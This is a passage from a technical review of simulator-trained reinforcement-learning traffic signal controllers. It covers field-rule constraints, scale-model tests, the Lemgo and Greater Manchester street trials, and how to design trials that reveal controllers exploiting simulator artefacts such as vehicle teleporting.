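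Masking also led policies to favour vehicles over pedestrians. The longest pedestrian waits rose from 14.1 to 18.7 seconds, while the longest vehicle waits fell. Favouring vehicles raised the score because the reward weighted a second of pedestrian waiting only a quarter as much as a second of vehicle waiting. A field controller wouldn't prevent this, because the longer waits break no timing rule.

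Other researchers now build the rules into training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), for example, the policy can choose only phases that the rings and barriers permit at that moment. This prevents it from learning to depend on a forbidden phase order, but it does not address SUMO's removal of stuck cars.

### A small replica with robot cars

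A scale model replaces the simulated cars with physical ones. In *Reproducible and Low-cost Sim-to-Real Environment for Traffic Signal Control*, Zhang, Vo and colleagues (2025) present LibSignal++, a 14-by-14-foot (about 4.3 by 4.3 metres) replica of a city road network. It has cameras, real signal controllers and an indoor positioning system that records where each vehicle went. The cars are small robots from Duckietown, a platform for teaching robotics.

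The published experiments tested three rule-based policies on junctions with three and four arms. The team repeated each test several times and measured how many vehicles got through, how long they waited and how much battery power they used. Duckietown's *Reproducible Sim-to-Real Traffic Signal Control Environment*, a summary of the project, says that the variation between repetitions was acceptable and lists learned policies as future work. The results so far support the test bed's repeatability, but don't show whether the gains a learned policy makes in simulation would carry over.

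Such a model could still expose some exploits. A robot stuck in the middle of the junction blocks the others, and one waiting at a red light stays there unless someone picks it up. An operator who lifts a stalled robot off the track does by hand what SUMO does by teleporting, so the log should record every removal. Cameras may miss a robot or count it twice, and comparing their readings with the positioning system's shows how the policy responds to these errors. Researchers can also degrade the sensor readings on purpose.

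The model is much less useful for safety margins and long queues. The required yellow time depends on how quickly people react and how hard full-size cars can brake, but a robot's control program doesn't have a driver's reaction time or temptation to speed up at yellow. Reproducing the queue of 106 cars left on the side street in the legal starvation example would take a lane about 21 metres long, even if each robot took up only 20 centimetres. A short run with a few robots would end long before that queue formed.

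### Which test to run first, and what to log

Testing should start with a software copy of the field rules, because it runs faster than real time and can use the same traffic as the earlier tests. The copy needs the intended junction's actual settings, including the pedestrian times. For example, Zhang and colleagues chose a 20-second maximum green for convenience in their hardware test, but a pedestrian might need 24 seconds.

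The next step is to replay the policy's requests to the real field controller without any traffic. If the software copy and the device respond differently, the copy is wrong and needs correcting before anyone interprets the results. Full hardware-in-the-loop runs can follow, with enough demand to cause queues. Testers should also create faults, for example by unplugging the connection, sending conflicting phases or leaving a detector stuck on. According to FHWA, a detector normally fails by calling for service continuously, which makes the field controller give that detector's phase the maximum green every cycle.

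A scale model is worth using mainly if the policy will depend on cameras or if the test is meant to show how blocked vehicles affect the junction.

For each request, the log should give the time, the phase requested and the phase that the lamps actually showed. From these, a checker can calculate:

- the share of requests refused, by type of phase change and by the rule that caused the refusal
- how many seconds each refusal kept the old phase running
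- the delay between each accepted request and the new green
- every fault, timeout and manual reset, with what the lamps showed meanwhile
- the longest red for each movement, and whether a call was in place during it

The share of refused requests can mislead if a policy repeats a request after it is refused. A refusal leaves the traffic almost unchanged, so the policy may make the same request at every decision until the state changes enough to alter its choice. Ten refusals in a row may therefore represent a single blocked change, so it helps to count both the refused requests and the separate runs of refusals.

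### When the gain disappears under the rules

If a policy's gain vanishes once the rules apply, the baseline should first be rerun under the same rules, as with a second simulator. A fixed plan with legal timings should barely change, but a greedy rule may lose as much as the learned policy. Switching on the rules one at a time can help explain the loss. A loss that appears with longer clearance times suggests that the policy changes phase too often, while one that appears only with the phase order suggests that it relied on phase changes the order forbids. Al Rafi and colleagues found that phase-order rules reduced performance relatively little on average, so a large loss from phase order alone is unusual enough to investigate.

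The next step is to test how much of the gain can be recovered. Here is an invented example, with gains in seconds over the same fixed plan:

| Test | Gain (s) |
|---|---|
| Original policy, no field rules | 40 |
| Original policy, illegal requests refused | 5 |
| Original policy, each illegal request replaced by its best legal choice | 18 |
| Policy retrained with the rules | 30 |

The rules removed 35 seconds of the gain. Replacing the illegal requests recovered 13 seconds, so part of the loss came from holding the old phase after each refusal. Retraining recovered another 12 seconds, which suggests the original policy hadn't learned to plan within the rules. The remaining 10 seconds may have depended on timings not allowed on the street, although a poor training run could also explain them. Telling which explanation is right would require several retrained policies.

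If retraining recovers almost none of the gain, the original advantage probably came from being able to change the lights at will in the simulator. If it recovers most of the gain, the retrained policy is a reasonable candidate for deployment. But that policy may have learned new behaviors, so it needs its own counts of removed, blocked and missing vehicles.

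## Judging the evidence from real intersections

Laboratory tests can show what a field controller accepts, but only a trial in live traffic shows how real drivers respond. Controllers trained in a simulator have operated traffic signals on public roads in at least two places, Lemgo in Germany and Greater Manchester in England, and both teams report shorter journeys. No published trial appears to measure how much of a gain depended on simulator artefacts. None documents an exploit carrying over to real signals, but the trials so far could easily have missed one.

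### One junction in Lemgo

The Lemgo trial has the most detailed public record. The research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA trained a policy in SUMO for the junction it had modelled in LemgoRL, then ran it at the real junction before the project ended in August 2022. According to its press release *Zukunft der Ampel wird weiter erforscht* (2022), the team had planned to equip a street with ten sets of signals but managed only one because fitting out the hardware took so much work.

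Cameras and radar sensors measured the traffic, and a computer in a roadside cabinet ran the policy. *KI zur Steuerung von Lichtsignalanlagen* (Müller, 2024), a presentation by project leader Arthur Müller, reports that the team used safety logic and masked annoying phase changes, as in its simulated tests.

Before the trial, Fraunhofer's *Traffic lights controlled using artificial intelligence* predicted from simulation that traffic flow would improve by 10–15%. On the street, vehicles' travel time was about 10% shorter than under the conventional control. This is the average of nine comparisons, each lasting one to several hours, in medium or heavy traffic. The team picked periods with very similar traffic volumes.

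Flow and travel time are different measures, so subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give a sim-to-real gap, even though the two look close. The choice of simulated figure matters even more. In the published LemgoRL tests, the learned policy cut vehicle waiting by 61% compared with a fixed plan. Comparing that figure with the 10% would suggest that the policy did far worse on the street, but most of the difference could come from the measure and the baseline.

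The cameras couldn't see cars queuing further back, so the team also checked Google's travel-time data for 300 metres in each direction, and travel times fell there too. Since 300 metres of lane holds about 40 queuing cars, the policy probably didn't get its good average by pushing queues just out of the cameras' view. The check is weaker for a quiet approach, where few drivers supply data.

The project's white paper, Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *KI4LSA Künstliche Intelligenz für Lichtsignalanlagen* (2023), mentions one change in behaviour, which was shorter phases in light traffic. The project members found this more pleasant because there was less needless waiting. The change does not suggest an exploit. The white paper also warns that the benefit shrinks as traffic approaches the junction's capacity, which no controller of this kind can raise.

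The white paper links the 10% gain to a 10–20% cut in emissions, but Müller's presentation gives the emissions figures as simulation results. The press release does the same for its figure of up to 20% fewer stops. The emissions and stops figures are therefore predictions and don't count as evidence from real intersections.

### Greater Manchester and Cambridge

The Manchester controllers come from VivaCity (formerly Vivacity Labs), which makes camera-based traffic sensors. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues, several of whom worked there, calibrated their SUMO model with three and a half months of sensor data. According to Intelligent Transport's *Transport for Greater Manchester roll out AI controlled traffic junctions* (2020), the company's first system went live early in 2020 and began controlling three neighbouring junctions in Salford at once that September. According to Connecting Cambridgeshire,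 a local public programme that later worked with the company, the trials eventually covered 15 junctions over four years.

The performance figures come from the vendor, VivaCity. *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, in Highways News, reports that waiting times in a simulation of six junctions were 45% lower than under vehicle-actuated control, which responds to detectors. In early street results, journey times on key routes were 30% shorter while the system was in control. Elsewhere, VivaCity reports that journey times through a junction fell by an average of 23% in its Manchester trials.

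These figures don't necessarily show a loss on the street either. Cutting waiting time by 45% makes a journey 30% shorter if drivers spend two-thirds of it waiting, and 23% shorter if they spend about half of it waiting.

| | Lemgo | Greater Manchester |
|---|---|---|
| Training simulator | SUMO | SUMO, for the junction in the published study |
| Junctions | 1 | 15 over four years |
| Safeguards | Separate safety logic, masking of unwanted phase changes | Field controller's minimum greens, clearance times and stage order |
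| Street evidence | Nine comparisons of one to several hours | Vendor's averages from trials |
| Comparison | Conventional control | Vehicle-actuated control in the simulation |
| Predicted gain | 10–15% better traffic flow | 45% less waiting (vendor's figure) |
| Measured gain | About 10% shorter travel time | 23% or 30% shorter journeys (vendor's figures) |
| Behaviour noted | Shorter phases in light traffic | None in these accounts |

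The operator's public comments add little evidence. A manager at Transport for Greater Manchester told Traffic Technology Today that the organisation was "really impressed" with the company's approach, but that remark includes no traffic measurements.

The published Manchester policy is unlikely to have learned to exploit teleporting by holding a car at red until the simulator removed it, because it discounted future rewards steeply. It decided every 0.6 seconds whether to extend the green, with a discount factor of 0.8, so a reward ten decisions (six seconds) later kept only 11% of its weight. A reward that arrived after 300 seconds of extensions would have had almost none. The policy could still have neglected a side street for other reasons, since it could extend a green indefinitely. The version used on the street may also have had different settings.

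The improvement in journey time seems to have disappeared in a later pilot in Cambridge. VivaCity's chief executive said journey times for motor traffic were similar to those under a "top-performing recalibrated MOVA8 system". MOVA is a conventional British program that uses detector data to adjust green times. The company presented the result as a success because its system also detected pedestrians and cyclists better.

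The Manchester gains could still be real despite the Cambridge result, because the junctions and comparison controllers differ. But the Cambridge result is a reason to check when the controller that a learned policy beat was last tuned. All five towns that Fraunhofer consulted after the Lemgo trial agreed that conventional signal programs fit the traffic less well over the years. A real gain over a neglected program may be no larger than the gain from retuning it.

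### Candidates without a confirmed trial

MARLIN, a learned controller from the University of Toronto, came close to running on a real street. Slides by El-Tantawy and Abdulhai (2014) listed field testing in Burlington, Ontario, as a stage of the project. The published test for a Burlington junction, *Assessment of Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Using Hardware in the Loop Simulation*, connected a real field controller to Paramics, a commercial microscopic simulator, so the cars were still simulated. The university's later version won an industry award for research and development (University of Toronto, *CivMin researchers win 2025 Excellence in R&D Award from ITS Canada*), but the award doesn't establish that the controller has run on a road.

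A team at Aston University in Birmingham trained a controller that works directly from camera images. *Fully-Autonomous, Vision-based Traffic Signal Control*, by Garg, Chli and Vogiatzis, has the subtitle "from Simulation to Reality", but in May 2022 the team was still hoping to start road tests that year, according to Traffic Technology Today (2022).

A 2020–2024 project in Ingolstadt, whose road network appears in many of the simulations above, aimed to test new AI-based signal control in live operation. According to KIVI Projektkonsortium's *Künstliche Intelligenz im Verkehrssystem Ingolstadts (KIVI)*, "AI" in that project also covered detecting road users, combining sensor data and predicting traffic. The stated aim therefore does not confirm that a simulator-trained policy ever chose the phases.

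heise online's *AI traffic lights in Hamm to work without AI in the afternoon* reports that the German city decided to switch off its AI signal control, supplied by Yunex, from 15:30 to 17:30 because of congestion. One suspected cause was traffic diverted by nearby roadworks. It isn't clear that the system learned in a simulator, so this can't be counted as a failed transfer from simulation. It does show that an exploit would be hard to recognise from congestion alone, because roadworks can cause the same jam.

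Chinese cities may have run learned controllers too. *Joint control of traffic signal phase sequence and timing* (Sun, Jia and colleagues, 2025) has four authors who work for the technology company Tencent, which shows commercial interest but not a deployment. Until someone has gone through reports by Chinese operators and vendors, a short list of European trials is weak evidence of how many there have been worldwide.

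### The dispute over whether anyone has deployed one

In 2023, Müller and Sabatelli wrote that learned signal control had never been deployed in the real world. This is odd, because Müller had led the Lemgo trial and in September 2022 told the press about its 10% gain. Their paper even includes a picture from a camera at the Lemgo junction.

The most charitable explanation is that by "deployed" they meant in routine service. Müller's presentation calls the Lemgo trial a proof of concept, and a few hours of supervised control are very different from running signals every day without researchers present. But the paper doesn't define the word, and it cites earlier publications for the statement, so the two may have just repeated what others had written.

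*The Real Deal*, the 2022 review by Chen and colleagues, made the same claim despite the Manchester trials, and its search method helps explain why. The researchers searched Google Scholar for reviews of learned signal control and followed the citations. Their extra searches for real deployments covered only controllers that don't use reinforcement learning. A company's trial is hard to find that way, and the Manchester paper mentions its deployment in half a sentence. In a project report, *Alleviating Traffic Congestion*, two of the three researchers, Fang and Sadeh, say that policies for several cooperating junctions are "not widely deployed", and a page later make the stronger claim that learned controllers have never been deployed.

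In 2020, Cabrejas Egea and colleagues used a looser definition, under which a controller is deployed if it manages real traffic. By that definition, both statements that nobody had deployed such a controller are wrong. Fraunhofer's claim that Lemgo was the first place in the world to use reinforcement learning at a real junction is very probably wrong too, because VivaCity's system was live in early 2020, when the Lemgo project was just starting.

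A checker can ask how many hours the policy controlled the signals on a public road, what could override it, and whether it is still running. By these criteria, Lemgo would count as a short trial at one junction, and Manchester as a longer programme with less published data.

### The obstacles named in 2022

*The Real Deal* is still useful because it identified four obstacles to deployment: unreliable detection, unreliable communications, compliance with rules that engineers can inspect, and the mix of road users. The street trials have eased some of these.

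Detection has improved the most. Cameras and radar can measure queues and waiting times that a loop in the road surface can't, but they still fail in bad conditions. A picture in Müller and Sabatelli's paper shows a car that the software missed on a rainy night. The team had trained the software on about 6,400 images, apparently all from daytime.

Even within the Lemgo junction, the first wireless link between the cameras and the cabinet kept dropping out, so the team changed to another frequency. *The Real Deal* was more concerned with links between junctions. The three Salford junctions show that a learned system can control neighbours together, but Lemgo's successor project went back to simulation. According to Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Project KISLEK*, it planned to evaluate linked junctions in a model of a street in Bremerhaven.

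Safety rules now pose little technical difficulty because a separate layer can block illegal requests, but official approval is harder to get. The Lemgo white paper found that local authorities, and to a large extent the approval bodies, weren't ready to assess a learned controller. The towns asked for a version of the German signal guidelines that covers AI. Four of the five junctions they put forward had signals from other manufacturers, and nobody had tested the system with those signals.

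The mix of road users is the least settled of the four. The Lemgo policy's reward included pedestrians' travel time, but the 10% gain is for vehicles only. In the simulated tests described earlier, masking illegal phases led the policies to favour vehicles over pedestrians, so it would be useful to know how long pedestrians waited on the street. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Lemgo-based Fraunhofer project KI4PED makes it onto UNESCO's list of best practices* describes a separate project in the town that built a crossing signal that detects pedestrians and adapts their green time.

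### Why a smaller gain on the street doesn't prove an exploit

Suppose a controller saves 15 seconds per vehicle in the simulator but only 5 on the street. An exploit could explain the 10-second gap, but so could several ordinary differences between the simulator and the street.

Differences between real and simulated drivers are one reason a controller's gain can shrink on the street even if it exploits nothing in the simulator. If simulated cars leave a queue every 2 seconds, a lane can discharge 1,800 cars an hour on a continuous green. If real cars leave every 2.2 seconds, it can discharge 1,636. A lane that gets 1,620 cars per hour of green is then at 90% of its capacity in the simulator and 99% on the street, where queues grow much longer and any controller has little room to improve things.

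Demand may also have changed since the traffic count used in the simulation. Detectors miss vehicles, and each request takes time to reach the lamps. Müller and Sabatelli add the shape of the junction to these differences, because simulation models often rely on public map data that can put a stop line in the wrong place.

A team can narrow down the cause by simulating the trial days again and correcting one difference at a time, for both the policy and its baseline. Here is an invented example:

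| Simulation of the trial days | Gain (s) |
|---|---|
| As predicted before the trial | 15 |
| With the traffic counted during the trial | 12 |
| And with the detectors' measured errors | 10 |
| And with the measured delay before each green | 9 |
| And with real drivers' time gaps | 8 |
| And with teleporting switched off | 5 |

In this example, teleporting accounts for 3 of the 10 missing seconds. As with the artefacts tested earlier, this figure depends on the order of the corrections, and it is small compared with the uncertainty of most street trials. If the measured gain is 5 seconds, give or take 4, the trial can't distinguish a true gain of 5 from one of 8. The average alone can't confirm that teleporting mattered, so the team has to look at what the policy did to the cars that SUMO would have removed.

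A real-world gain that matches the simulator's prediction doesn't prove that a controller is free of exploits either. Lighter traffic on the trial days might add 3 seconds to the gain while a failed exploit takes 3 away. The trial can also miss queues beyond the detectors' range if it scores the policy with those same detectors.

### What the lack of a documented exploit is worth

The Lemgo and Manchester results don't include a dependent share, the fraction of a gain that disappears when an artefact is turned off. They also don't include counts of vehicles that were teleported or never inserted during training. Müller and Sabatelli warn that reinforcement learning tends to exploit the faulty parts of a simulation, but they take this from work on robots and don't report seeing it in Lemgo.

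How reassuring this is depends on whether the trials would have revealed an exploit. Let p be the probability, before the trial, that a controller has learned a particular exploit, and d the chance that the trial would reveal it if so. If the trial reveals nothing, and false alarms don't occur, the probability becomes

p(1 − d)/(1 − pd)

If p is 20% and a trial finds no exploit, the probability falls to about 2% if the trial would catch the exploit nine times in ten, but only to about 17% if it would catch it one time in five.

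A trial that reports average travel time is closer to the second case when the problem is a stranded side street. In the earlier example, never serving the side street would add about 3,750 vehicle-seconds of delay on a real road. That averages only 1.1 seconds per vehicle at the junction, even though the first driver on the side street waits for an hour.

The Lemgo trial is better evidence against an exploit that affects most of the traffic. If the policy had depended on cars vanishing from the busy approaches, long queues would have built up there, and travel times would probably have risen in the cameras' view, further back, or both. The safety logic also prevented conflicting greens and short clearance times. The published averages don't show whether a few drivers or pedestrians waited much longer than before.

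### Designing a trial that could reveal an exploit

A trial is more likely to find an exploit if the team decides in advance what to look for. For example, if SUMO mostly teleported cars from one side street during training, the team could start by watching that street.

| Suspected habit | What to measure on the street | Sign that it has carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Starving a minor movement | How long its signal stays red while someone waits | Very long reds on the movement that lost cars to teleporting |
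| Hiding queues from the detectors | Queues or travel times further upstream | Measured queues shrink while those behind them grow |
| Blocking the junction | Video of the junction's interior | Cars still stuck inside when the cross street gets green |
| Relying on short clearance times | Phase changes per hour and time lost at each | Many more changes than the baseline, with little gain |

Before the policy takes control, it can run in the background for a week or two, receiving the real detector data and logging the phases it would request while the existing controller runs the lights. This test is safe and can expose faulty sensors or strange requests. It can't show what happens after the policy has changed the traffic, because the existing controller is still shaping the queues.

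In the live part, the two controllers should alternate by day. Switching every hour would be quicker, but one controller would inherit the other's queues. The team can pair similar days, such as two consecutive Tuesdays, and toss a coin to decide which controller goes first. Roadworks and school holidays then affect both about equally. If σ is the standard deviation of the difference between paired days and δ the gain the team wants to be able to detect, the number of pairs should be about

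n = 7.84 σ²/δ²

Suppose trips take 80 seconds and the differences within pairs of days have a standard deviation of 10 seconds. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 13 pairs, or 26 days, if the gain is 10%, and 49 pairs if it is 5%. With only nine pairs, the 95% interval would extend about 7.7 seconds either way, so the interval around a measured gain of 8 seconds would barely exclude zero.

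The team has to measure demand by the number of vehicles that wanted to use the junction. If it counts only those that reach the cameras, a policy that holds cars further back will make its own days look quieter. The team would then match a bad day under the policy with a quiet one under the existing controller, and the comparison would hide some of the damage. The team should therefore count vehicles and start timing each trip upstream of the longest expected queue.

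The result of a field test also depends on the hours it covers. *Deploying a Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control Algorithm* (Wang, Severino and colleagues, 2022) describes a field test of a controller that plans ahead with a traffic model. The test was run at the places and times with the greatest potential for saving energy. This is a sensible way to show that a system can work, but a gain from the most promising hours will overstate the average. The test may also miss an exploit that appears only in other conditions, such as late at night when one car waits at an otherwise empty junction.

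Results should be reported separately for each approach and for pedestrians. For every movement, the team needs the longest wait and the number of times its phase was skipped while someone was waiting. Alternating controllers by day doesn't give drivers time to change their routes. After the paired days, a few weeks under the policy alone would show whether drivers start to avoid a street where the policy makes them wait too long. Fewer cars would then wait there, so the average wait could fall even if the policy still served that street badly.

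The team should also agree on stopping rules before the first day. For example, the existing controller could take over whenever someone has waited three minutes at red, a queue reaches the next junction, or a detector fails. The three-minute rule would protect the drivers on the side street, but it would also hide the exploit from anyone who looked only at waiting times. In the earlier example, the existing controller would take over for each of the ten cars, so the team has to log every takeover and count it against the policy.

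Harm is a reason to stop the trial at any time, but a good early result is not, because early averages vary a lot and stopping on a high one exaggerates the gain. Data from a day that was cut short should stay in the comparison, since leaving out the policy's worst days would make it look better than it was.
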